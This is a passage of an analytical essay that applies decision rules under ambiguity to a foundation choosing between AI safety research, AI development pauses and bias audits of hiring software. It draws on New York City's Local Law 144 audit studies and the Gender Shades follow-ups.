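These episodes show that a company can stop for weeks when it chooses the start and end dates, but not that it would stop for months while its rivals gained on it. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to Rodriguez. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. A law could solve this problem for both companies, because no company would then have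 to slow down first.

Older moratoria give some grounds for hope. Biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after a 1975 conference on precautions at Asilomar. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, one of Gan's examples, did bind commercial producers in nearly every country, on terms the parties could check.

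The year provides much less evidence about risk than about feasibility. Nobody has estimated from evidence how much any of these pauses changed the probability of a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could when so many other things were changing at once.

### Which assumptions make a pause harmful

The formula for research with spillover also fits a pause. The remaining danger is p(1 − e) + s, where e now measures what people achieve with the extra time, and s is the danger from less careful developers or secret projects. In the table, p is 0.20, and every value of e and s is a guess.

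| Pause and assumption | Lowest e | Highest s, in points | Harm prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company waits six weeks and keeps its lead | 0.0005 | 0 | 100 | Audits win by 400 |
| One company waits six weeks and a less careful rival overtakes it | 0 | 0.1 | −1,000 | Audits win by 1,500 |
| US companies slow down for a year and China stays behind | 0.05 | 0.2 | 8,000 | Pause wins by 7,500 |
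| US companies slow down for a year and China takes the lead | 0.05 | 2 | −10,000 | Audits win by 10,500 |
| A treaty halts development and inspectors catch cheats in time | 0.20 | 0.5 | 35,000 | Pause wins by 34,500 |
| A treaty halts development and a secret project succeeds | 0.20 | 6 | −20,000 | Audits win by 20,500 |

At this p, each percentage point of s offsets 0.05 of e. If a director can't rule out that displaced work adds one point of danger, the low end of her range for e must therefore be above 0.0525 before she prefers the pause to audits. At a p of 0.70, the same point would offset only 0.014 of e, so pauses look better to people who think the danger is great. This assumes that s stays the same as p rises. But if AI is dangerous because nobody can control it, a less careful rival's system is probably more dangerous too, and s should rise with p.

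For the slowdown, the lower bound is positive only if she can rule out both a less careful country taking the lead and the extra year achieving nothing or doing harm. ChinaTalk's estimates help rule out the first, as long as the slowdown is short. The second is harder to rule out because Gan's results for useless safety research are negative for two of the three rules. A slowdown that comes early and reserves computing power for safety has the best chance of a positive lower bound. The result for the treaty depends almost entirely on whether inspectors could find a secret project before it succeeded. A company pause can hardly come out ahead in either case because its effect is so small, though it may have benefits the table omits, such as giving engineers practice at stopping.

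A foundation, unlike a legislature, can only make a slowdown more likely, by funding something such as a campaign or better verification tools. Even on the hopeful assumption that the treaty would prevent 35,000 units of harm, a grant would have to raise the chance of such a treaty by 1.4 percentage points to match the audits. Few grants could reliably do that. The director could hardly rule out that her grant would make no difference, or that it would lead to a harmful kind of slowdown.

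If p is very high because alignment is very hard, a year or two of research achieves little, and only a much longer halt would help. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and therefore wants an international agreement. But in Gan's model longer halts are harder to maintain, so humanity may be unable to sustain a long enough pause in the worlds where it most needs one.

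## Setting the range for bias audits

Bias audits have come out ahead in most comparisons so far because, in the running example, they are guaranteed to produce a benefit of 500 units. The ranges for research and pauses had to allow for failure and backfire, and the range for audits should too.

People tend to see audits as the safe choice because the harm is well documented. For *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software in 2017 to see how well it could guess from a photograph whether a face was a man's or a woman's. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that IBM's error rate was 34.4 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Another team could repeat the measurement, so there is little ambiguity about this hazard. But the director can't tell from the size of the gap whether paying for audits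 would narrow it.

An audit law reduces discrimination only if several things happen in turn. The law must cover the hiring tool, the auditor must get data on how the employer uses it and measure something that matters to applicants, and the employer must publish the result. Then somebody must fix or drop the tool, and hiring decisions must change as a result.

Suppose biased hiring tools cause 10,000 units of harm in a city. If audits cover a tenth of that harm, auditors detect half of what the audits cover, and employers fix half of what the auditors detect, the audits reduce the harm by 250 units. If employers fix nothing, the audits don't reduce the harm at all, however much harm the tools cause.

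### What New York City requires

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three conditions that employers and employment agencies must meet under Local Law 144 before they use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates must have received notice. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

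The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.36 divided by 0.50, or 0.72. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

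The audit required by the New York law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case about a system that automatically screened out all older applicants (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). This is one of the best-documented cases of discrimination by hiring software, but the New York audit would not have tested for it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

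### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. As a result, one employer may need an audit when another using the same software doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets these conditions, and outsiders can't easily check that decision.

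In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages.

These figures don't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, some had decided that theirs didn't count, and some may have sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is a poor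 guide to warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports that some auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

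Employers have a good reason to keep bad results private, because a published ratio of 0.6 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and a federal discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers publish selectively, but their data are what one would expect if employers did. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime.

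### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the small number of low ratios that Wright and colleagues found, because each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group fell below four-fifths of the white rate, which is the kind of disparity people worry about most. The rest had no clear pattern, and some may be due to chance in small groups.

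Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the auditor did not know it for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9. Another 25 applicants have no recorded sex. If all 25 are women and the tool rejects them all, the women's selection rate is 45 out of 125, and their ratio is 0.72. If all 25 are women and the tool advances them all, the ratio is 1.12.

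Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure is 28 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first assumption is unlikely to hold, but even under the second, an employer with good published ratios may be using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule.

Some audits had little connection with how the tool was actually used. When an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data, and in one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Auditors may also pool the records of several employers, so a firm can post an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions.

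The median can also be the wrong cutoff for measuring the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio at that cutoff is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

These problems would matter less if researchers could track the ratios over time. For 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024. Some of these used data from the same period as the earlier report, and employers often replaced the old report with the new one. Nobody could tell what a better ratio meant without knowing whether the tool had changed. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

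### How the city enforced the law

The city relies on complaints, but an applicant seldom knows that a tool has rejected her. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". His office made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take her complaint to the employer it concerned.

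The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison leaves out employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more help from the city's technology office and closer reading of audits. DLA Piper told its clients to expect stricter enforcement.

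That may be right for employers that publish a poor audit. But the department declined to find out why so few people complain, or to set up a way to look for unreported violations. An employer that publishes nothing therefore still runs little risk, and closer scrutiny of employers that publish gives others another reason not to. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement, yet even they say only that the promises could make enforcement more consistent.

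### What changed after an audit named three companies

The *Gender Shades* study was a different kind of audit, because no law required it and the companies neither commissioned nor paid for it. Buolamwini and Gebru used the products as any software developer could, sent the companies their results in December 2017, and named them publicly two months later. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups tested.

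| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of getting the results. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while the rate for lighter-skinned men, which had little room to fall, hardly changed. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. This is much better evidence that companies responded to an audit than anything from New York.

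The comparison with Amazon and Kairos doesn't prove that the audit caused the whole improvement. Nobody tested those two companies in 2017, so they may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. They also weren't chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its technology to the police. The size and timing of the changes, and the companies' statements, make it hard to believe that the audit had no effect, but they don't show how much of the improvement it caused.

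The improvement may also be narrower than it looks, because a company can fix the fault found in an audit and leave a more dangerous one alone. The companies did not have the test photographs, but they knew which task the researchers had chosen. A later study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covered 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

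The follow-up also didn't measure what happened to people. If the software misclassifies someone's sex, the error may be harmless or may lock that person out of an account, depending on what a developer has built with the software. The director would need to know how often such harms occurred before and after the update, and she can't learn that from error rates on a set of photographs.

### How audits could do harm

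A bad audit can give false assurance. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified applicants from one group each year, and wary managers catch and reverse 30 of those rejections. If a pass persuades the managers to stop checking, 30 more qualified applicants lose out each year, even though the software hasn't changed.

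Companies can also choose flattering figures. In its own version of the *Gender Shades* test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. An employer under a law like New York's has similar choices, such as which records to pool and which period to cover.

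Audits could also move discrimination somewhere else. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York. That removes any bias the software introduced, but people then make the decisions, and no law requires anyone to publish the impact ratios of those decisions. If the software had a ratio of 0.75 and the managers who replace it have a ratio of 0.65, the audit law has made hiring less fair.

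Wright and colleagues also cite research in which disclosure backfired. Equal-opportunity statements sometimes reduced the number of applications from minority job seekers. Some statements encouraged applicants to reveal their background to employers who then discriminated against them. This research makes it plausible that audits could backfire in a similar way, but it didn't study audits and so doesn't show that any have.

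Finally, an audit that changes nothing still costs money. The running example compares grants of equal size, so it already accounts for what the foundation pays, but it leaves out what employers pay for auditors and lawyers. Employers could have spent that money on something more useful.

The director should set the range for b by the same standard she used for catastrophe and for research. A benefit of zero clearly meets that standard for a law like New York's. So does a small amount of harm, since the law could create false assurance or prompt a switch to more biased managers. A very large backfire is harder to justify including, because no study described here found one. But that is only weak evidence against it, because the law leaves researchers so little to observe.

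### If audits might also achieve nothing

Several earlier results change once the lowest benefit of audits falls below 500 units. The table compares audits with research at the highest p in the running example, 0.20. The harm of 200 units is only illustrative, and the effect of 0.006 is the invented lower bound for a monitor of systems already in use.

| Lowest effect of research | Audits save at least 500 | Audits might achieve nothing | Audits might do 200 units of harm |
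|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | Research wins by 700 | Research wins by 1,200 | Research wins by 1,400 |
| 0 | Audits win by 500 | Tie | Research wins by 200 |
| −0.02 | Audits win by 4,500 | Audits win by 4,000 | Audits win by 3,800 |

In the middle cell, any guaranteed benefit would break the tie. If the director could show that the research lowers p by at least one part in ten thousand, it would save 20 units at the highest p and win. If she could show that the audits lead employers to hire a few qualified people they would otherwise have rejected, and do no harm elsewhere, the audits would win.

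With a lowest benefit of zero, a director who is cautious about the world and one who is cautious about their own contribution also now both prefer the research. Research with a known effect of 0.04 saves at least 400 units, which is less than 500 but more than zero.

Audits still rank above research in the bottom row because their backfire is much smaller. But if audits might do harm, leaving the money unspent is better than making either grant.

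### Audits with a better-supported lower bound

A foundation can pay for audits without waiting for a law. The evidence is strongest for outside audits of a product that many organisations use, where the auditor names the company and repeats the same test later. The auditor chooses the product and the measure, and the company can't withhold the result. Fixing the product once can also help everyone who uses it, whereas New York's law requires each employer to get its own audit of software that it usually leases and can't change.

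The figures for the three named companies give a rough lower bound on an audit's effect. IBM improved least, and its gap fell by about half. Suppose a biased product does 2,000 units of harm, and an audit would lead its maker to halve the gap. If the director credits the audit with half of that improvement, and assumes that at least a fifth of the harm is proportional to the gap, the audit prevents at least 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 100, units of harm. Research would then need a lowest effect above 0.0005 to beat this audit, compared with 0.0025 to beat the original audits.

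Apart from IBM's improvement, these inputs are guesses, and three companies in the news are a small sample for predicting how others will respond. A maker of hiring software might ignore the audit, which would bring the lower bound back to zero. Its software might also be harder to test, because employers and the auditors they hire usually can't see the data and inner workings of a vendor's system. The foundation could reduce both risks by choosing products that its auditors can test from outside, for instance by submitting matched applications, and whose makers have fixed reported faults before.

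A legislature can do more, because it can require a response. Wright and colleagues suggest that a law should cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. That would end most of the uncertainty about who needs an audit. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send each report to a public archive, in a standard format and with the tool's version number, so that researchers can compare results from year to year. For very large online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act goes further than publishing numbers. It requires audits of whether the platforms comply with the act, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

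For hiring, the corresponding step would be a minimum impact ratio, which Wright and colleagues also consider. An employer whose tool fell below it would have to repair the tool or stop using it, rather than just publish the bad result. Employers would then have a stronger motive to choose convenient data, so the auditor would need the employer's own complete records and the cut-off scores it really uses. The law would also have to require measurement of the managers who take over when an employer drops its software. Without that, nobody could rule out that applicants end up worse off, and the lower bound would still be below zero.

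## Running the same numbers through other decision rules

So far the director has followed maxmin. Other cautious rules may not lead her to reject research as soon as she doubts its effect. Comparing them with maxmin will show whether the reversal comes from caution in general or from judging each grant by its worst prior alone. We use the original numbers, in which a catastrophe is a loss of a million units, p lies between 0.01 and 0.20, and audits are certain to save 500 units. The evidence from New York suggests that 500 is too high.

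The table shows which grant each rule favours. The weight on the lowest expected utility is α.

| Rule | Known effect: 0.04 | Possible failure: 0 to 0.08 | Possible backfire: −0.02 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the midpoints | Research | Research | Research |
| Maxmin | Research | Audits | Audits |
| α-maxmin | Research if α is above 0.013 | Research if α is below 0.375 | Research if α is below 0.10 |
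| Smooth model | Research | Research, unless aversion is extreme | Research, unless aversion is very strong |
| Minimax regret | Research | Research | Research |
| Agreement of all priors | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

### Expected utility

Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent to ambiguity, so her choice is a useful benchmark. Suppose she gives equal weight to the four combinations of the highest and lowest p with the highest and lowest e. In the backfire case, research saves −4,000, 20,000, −200 or 1,000 units. The average is 4,200, while audits save 500. Using the midpoints also gave 4,200 for research in all three cases.

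This rule is attractive because everything she believes affects the result. She weighs the possible loss of 4,000 units against the possible gain of 20,000, and she would give the loss more weight if she came to think it more likely. The main objection is that she has to supply those weights even though her problem was not knowing the probabilities. The exact weights matter little in this example, because with an average e of 0.04, research is the better choice as long as the average p is above 0.0125.

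But the midpoints can mislead her if the effect depends on the danger. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that p is 0.20 and research raises it by a fiftieth, or that p is 0.01 and research cuts it by a tenth. The midpoints are the same as before, but research now does 1,500 units of harm on average, so someone with no aversion to ambiguity would turn it down too. Whether research backfires where the danger is greatest therefore matters under expected utility as well as under maxmin.

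### How much a country should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied expected utility to a whole economy. A representative person decides how much of her income to give up over the next ten years or so to lower a one-time risk of extinction. If she spends x, the remaining risk is

r(1 − m) + r × m × exp(−cx),

where r is the risk if she spends nothing, m is the share of it that money can remove, and c measures how effective the money is. In the main version r is 1 per cent, m is one half, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, as US agencies roughly do, and gives no weight to future generations.

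With these figures, the person should spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Different assumptions about the hazard or the effect could change the recommended spending a good deal. It falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large, to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2 per cent if spending a full year's national income would remove only a fifth of the removable risk.

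To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations. Each drew r from between 0 and 2 per cent, m from between 0 and 1, and the effectiveness of spending from a similarly wide range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income. It was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in 33.1 per cent. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, explains the zeros as cases where the risk is negligible or the efforts would be ineffective, so they combine ignorance about the hazard with ignorance about the effect of spending.

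However, each simulation finds the best spending for someone who already knows the right figures, and the average of those answers isn't the best choice for someone who has to spend before she knows. Suppose she is unsure only about r and m, and thinks they are unrelated, as in the simulations. Her expected utility then depends only on their averages, so she should still spend 15.8 per cent, even though spending nothing would turn out to be right in some cases.

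Jones also assumes that spending never raises the risk. Even under that assumption, a maxmin chooser would spend nothing, because the range for m includes values arbitrarily close to zero, so in the worst case the money achieves nothing. The same ranges can therefore justify giving up a substantial part of national income or none of it, depending on the decision rule.

### Giving some weight to the best case

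Under α-maxmin, α is the weight on the worst case and 1 − α is the weight on the best, as in the doctor's case. (Buchak uses the opposite convention.) The next table shows research's lead over audits in each comparison.

| What she knows about e | Lead when both grants are at their worst | Lead when both are at their best | Research wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known effect: 0.04 | 7,500 | −100 | α is above 0.013 |
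| Possible failure: 0 to 0.08 | −500 | 300 | α is below 0.375 |
| Possible backfire: −0.02 to 0.10 | −4,500 | 500 | α is below 0.10 |

For example, research is the better choice in the backfire case if 500(1 − α) is greater than 4,500α, so α, the weight on the worst case, must be below 0.10. A director who gives the worst case a weight of only 0.2 would still choose audits, so on this evidence the reversal seems to require very little caution.

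The result is less impressive than it looks. Both grants have their best outcome when p is 0.01, and research can do little good when the danger is that small. Research saves 20,000 units when p is 0.20 and it cuts p by a tenth, but total harm in that case is neither the lowest nor the highest, so the case gets no weight at any value of α. People usually regard an α of one half as neutral towards ambiguity. At that value, audits come out 2,000 units ahead in the backfire case, although research is ahead by 3,700 units on average.

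The rule has the advantage of letting a person be partly cautious without assigning a probability to every prior. Ghirardato and Marinacci (2004) provided axioms for a version of it in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*. But if there are finitely many possible states of the world, those axioms allow α to be only zero or one.

*Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility* points out another drawback of α-maxmin, which doesn't include expected utility as a special case when there is any ambiguity. The director could instead use the contraction rule, which does include expected utility because it mixes the worst case with the average. If her averages are the midpoints, she chooses research as long as the worst case gets less than 88 per cent of the weight when research might fail, or less than 45 per cent when it might backfire. So most of the apparent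 fragility of research under α-maxmin comes from mixing the worst case with the best instead of with the average.

### Giving more weight to the bad cases without ignoring the others

Berger and colleagues used the smooth ambiguity model for their doctors. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, developed it as an alternative to rules like maxmin. The director gives each prior P a weight w(P), which is how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. Option f then has the score

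V(f) = Σ w(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)]).

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as outcomes improve, a fall in expected utility lowers φ more than an equal rise raises it, and she is averse to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues show that constant ambiguity aversion gives φ an exponential form. For ranking options, we can write it as φ(x) = −exp(−kx), where a larger k means more aversion and brings the rule closer to maxmin.

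In the backfire case, suppose again that the four combinations of p and e are equally likely, and measure k per 10,000 units of harm. When p is 0.20, audits leave an expected loss of 199,500 units, while research leaves 204,000 if it backfires and 180,000 if it works. The two combinations with p at 0.01 add almost nothing to the scores once k is near 1. After dividing by the term for audits, research wins if

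exp(0.45k) + exp(−1.95k) < 2.

Research can lose by 4,500 units or win by 19,500, which appear here as 0.45 and 1.95. At k = 1.48 the left side is 1.946 + 0.056, or almost exactly 2, so the director switches to audits at about that value of k.

It is hard to tell from the number alone whether an aversion of 1.48 is large. One way to judge is by how bad the ambiguous danger seems to her before she acts. The second column of the table gives the known chance of catastrophe that she would find as bad as an equal chance that p is 1 or 20 per cent. The last column expresses research's lead as an equivalent amount of certain harm.

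| Aversion k, per 10,000 units | Equally bad known chance of catastrophe | Research's lead over audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 3,700 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 5,900 |
| 0.5 | 18.6% | 4,100 |
| 1 | 19.3% | 1,600 |
| 1.48 | 19.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 19.7% | −1,100 |

A director switches to audits only if she is so averse to ambiguity that she treats an even chance of 1 or 20 per cent almost like a certain 20 per cent. Milder aversion favours research. At k = 0.1, research leads by more than it does with no aversion, because she gives more weight to the dangerous worlds, where research also does the most good on average. Her fear of a backfire in those worlds outweighs this only when k is much higher. If research might fail but can't backfire, k has to reach about 13.9 before audits win.

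Under this model, the reversal happens only when caution is nearly as extreme as maxmin, but the switching point depends on the stakes. If a catastrophe caused a loss of two million units instead of one million, the director would switch at a k of about 0.79. With a constant k, a larger catastrophe increases both the possible gain and the possible backfire, and a strongly averse person gives more weight to the backfire.

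The model usefully separates what a person believes (the weights) from how she feels about ambiguity (φ), so two directors can share the same information and differ only in caution. But each director has to say how likely each prior is, and one who could do that with confidence might wonder why she shouldn't just maximise expected utility. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that she may regard her own estimate of a 20 per cent chance that a prior is right as less solid than a known 20 per cent chance in a lottery.

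Their axioms also refer to bets on which prior is right, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle such a bet about AI. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derived the smooth model from choices among ordinary options. They studied the special case where the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That assumption suits repeated events, such as defects in a factory's products, better than extinction, which can happen only once.

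### Keeping the largest mistake small

In decision theory, regret is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best available option would have achieved. Under minimax regret, the director finds each grant's largest possible regret and picks the grant for which it is smallest.

| What she knows about e | Largest regret of research | Largest regret of audits | Share of a divisible budget for research |
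|---|---|---|---|
| Known effect: 0.04 | 100 | 7,500 | 99% |
| Possible failure: 0 to 0.08 | 500 | 15,500 | 97% |
| Possible backfire: −0.02 to 0.10 | 4,500 | 19,500 | 81% |

In the backfire case, research does worst when it raises a danger of 0.20 by a fiftieth. It then causes 4,000 units of harm, while audits would have prevented 500, so its regret is 4,500. If research would instead have cut the same danger by a tenth, a director who paid for audits prevented 500 units of harm when she could have prevented 20,000, so her regret is 19,500. Research therefore does much better under a cautious rule that requires no weights on the priors. Regret is the same whether she scores total harm or her own contribution, because the harm that would have happened anyway cancels out.

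*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) defends the rule for public policy on the grounds that a choice whose largest possible regret is small is close to the best one whatever the truth turns out to be. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) considers a planner choosing between an established treatment with a known effect and an innovation whose effect could be better or worse. Planners commonly stay with the established treatment until there is strong evidence for the new one, but Manski sees no reason why wrongly adopting the innovation should count for more than wrongly rejecting it. In the running example, audits are the established treatment, although the effect of real audits is not well established.

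If the budget is divisible, the same rule tells her to split it. Manski shows that the innovation's share should be the most by which it could beat the alternative, divided by the sum of that figure and the most by which it could lose. Here that is

19,500 / (19,500 + 4,500) = 0.8125,

so about 81 per cent goes to research and 19 per cent to audits. If research would have been better, she regrets 19 per cent of 19,500 units, and if audits would have been better, she regrets 81 per cent of 4,500. Both come to about 3,660, which is less than the 4,500 she risks by putting everything into research. Maxmin gave her no reason to split in any of the three cases. The calculation assumes that half a grant does half as much good, which may be false for research that achieves nothing below a certain size.

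Manski's example of a deadly disease shows why splitting is attractive. Only one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and everyone needs one at once. Giving each treatment to half the population guarantees that half survive. It would also show which one works in time for later patients, which a planner might value too. But no split of an AI budget guarantees that half of humanity survives. Manski makes a similar point about carbon emissions, where a government can vary the rules from firm to firm, but everyone shares the same climate. Similarly, a legislature considering a pause can't try one future with a pause and another without.

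Minimax regret faces two serious objections. One is that its choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody picks. Suppose the director can also support a pause, and p is 0.20. If research would backfire, the pause saves 30,000 units by stopping the release of dangerous systems that pass flawed tests. If research would work well, the pause delays it and does 20,000 units of harm.

| Grant | Saved if research backfires | Saved if research works well | Largest regret without the pause | Largest regret with it |
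|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | −4,000 | 20,000 | 4,500 | 34,000 |
| Audits | 500 | 500 | 19,500 | 29,500 |
| Pause | 30,000 | −20,000 | Not available | 40,000 |

Once the pause is available, she switches from research to audits without choosing the pause, even though neither grant has changed. Gulko and Leung (2018) note in *Maximin Safety* that regret depends on which options are available, but that adding an option that is worse than another in every circumstance makes no difference. Adding an offer to burn the money would therefore not affect her choice, but adding a rival proposal with some merit might. An advocate could thus influence her by choosing which proposals she sees.

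The other objection is that she becomes vulnerable to exaggerated hopes. When research might fail or backfire, it has the smaller maximum regret if the midpoint of the range for e is above 0.0025, whereas maxmin requires the lowest e to be above that figure. If an enthusiast persuades her that research might halve the danger, she would fund it even if it might also raise the danger by 49 per cent. She therefore needs as much evidence for the top of her range as a maxmin director needs for the bottom.

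### Choosing only what every prior supports

A more modest approach is to rank one option above another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of this kind in the 1980s. Under a related rule called maximality, an option is acceptable unless another is better under every prior.

Neither research nor audits beats the other in this way in any of the three cases. When research might fail or backfire, it might save less than audits. Even when she knows that e is 0.04, audits save more if p is between 0.01 and 0.0125. That is about 1 per cent of the width of her range, but it prevents a ranking. If she could raise the lowest p to just above 0.0125, research would beat audits in that case. The only option she can reject is leaving the money unspent, because audits always save 500 units.

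Such rules have the advantage of not going beyond the evidence. If each member of a foundation's board holds a different prior from the set, all of them can accept a ranking that holds under every prior. But the rules give no guidance on most of the choices for which people want a rule, and a foundation has to do something with its money even if its board can't agree on a ranking.

Bewley proposed inertia, which means keeping the status quo until an alternative is better under every prior. The director would then continue with whichever grant the foundation already makes, only because it came first. Without inertia, a series of acceptable choices can leave her worse off for certain. Suppose she funds a research grant that might backfire, and each change of plan loses her 100 units. Switching to audits is acceptable, and so is switching back. If she does both, she ends up with the original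 grant and 200 fewer units.

### What a maxmin chooser leaves out

The most common objection to maxmin is that it ignores every prior except the worst one. Suppose the director thinks there is a 99% chance that research cuts p by a tenth and a 1% chance that it raises p by a fiftieth. If she keeps the second possibility in her set, she funds audits under maxmin, just as she would if the two were equally likely. Under the smooth model, moving from equal odds to these raises the switching point from 1.48 to about 10.2, so she would need far more aversion to reject research.

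A defender of maxmin can reply that a mildly cautious person has a small set of priors, so the director could leave out a backfire with a 1 in 100 chance. This makes the rule less extreme, but the important judgement becomes which priors to include. Klibanoff and colleagues object that the set then reflects both what a person believes and how cautious she is. If the director turns down research because her set includes −0.02, her colleagues can't tell whether she has evidence of a backfire or just dislikes the possibility, so they don't know whether better evidence would change her mind.

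Maxmin has a better defence when she has no basis for weighting the priors. By following it and paying for audits, she guarantees that the expected loss will be at most 199,500 units, whichever prior in the set is correct. But that is only 500 units better than doing nothing, and she gives up the chance of reducing the loss to 180,000. A guarantee is worth more when it keeps someone above a level that matters, as when a family avoids an investment that could lose them their home. Here, both grants leave humanity in nearly the same danger in the worst case, so this defence of maxmin is weak.

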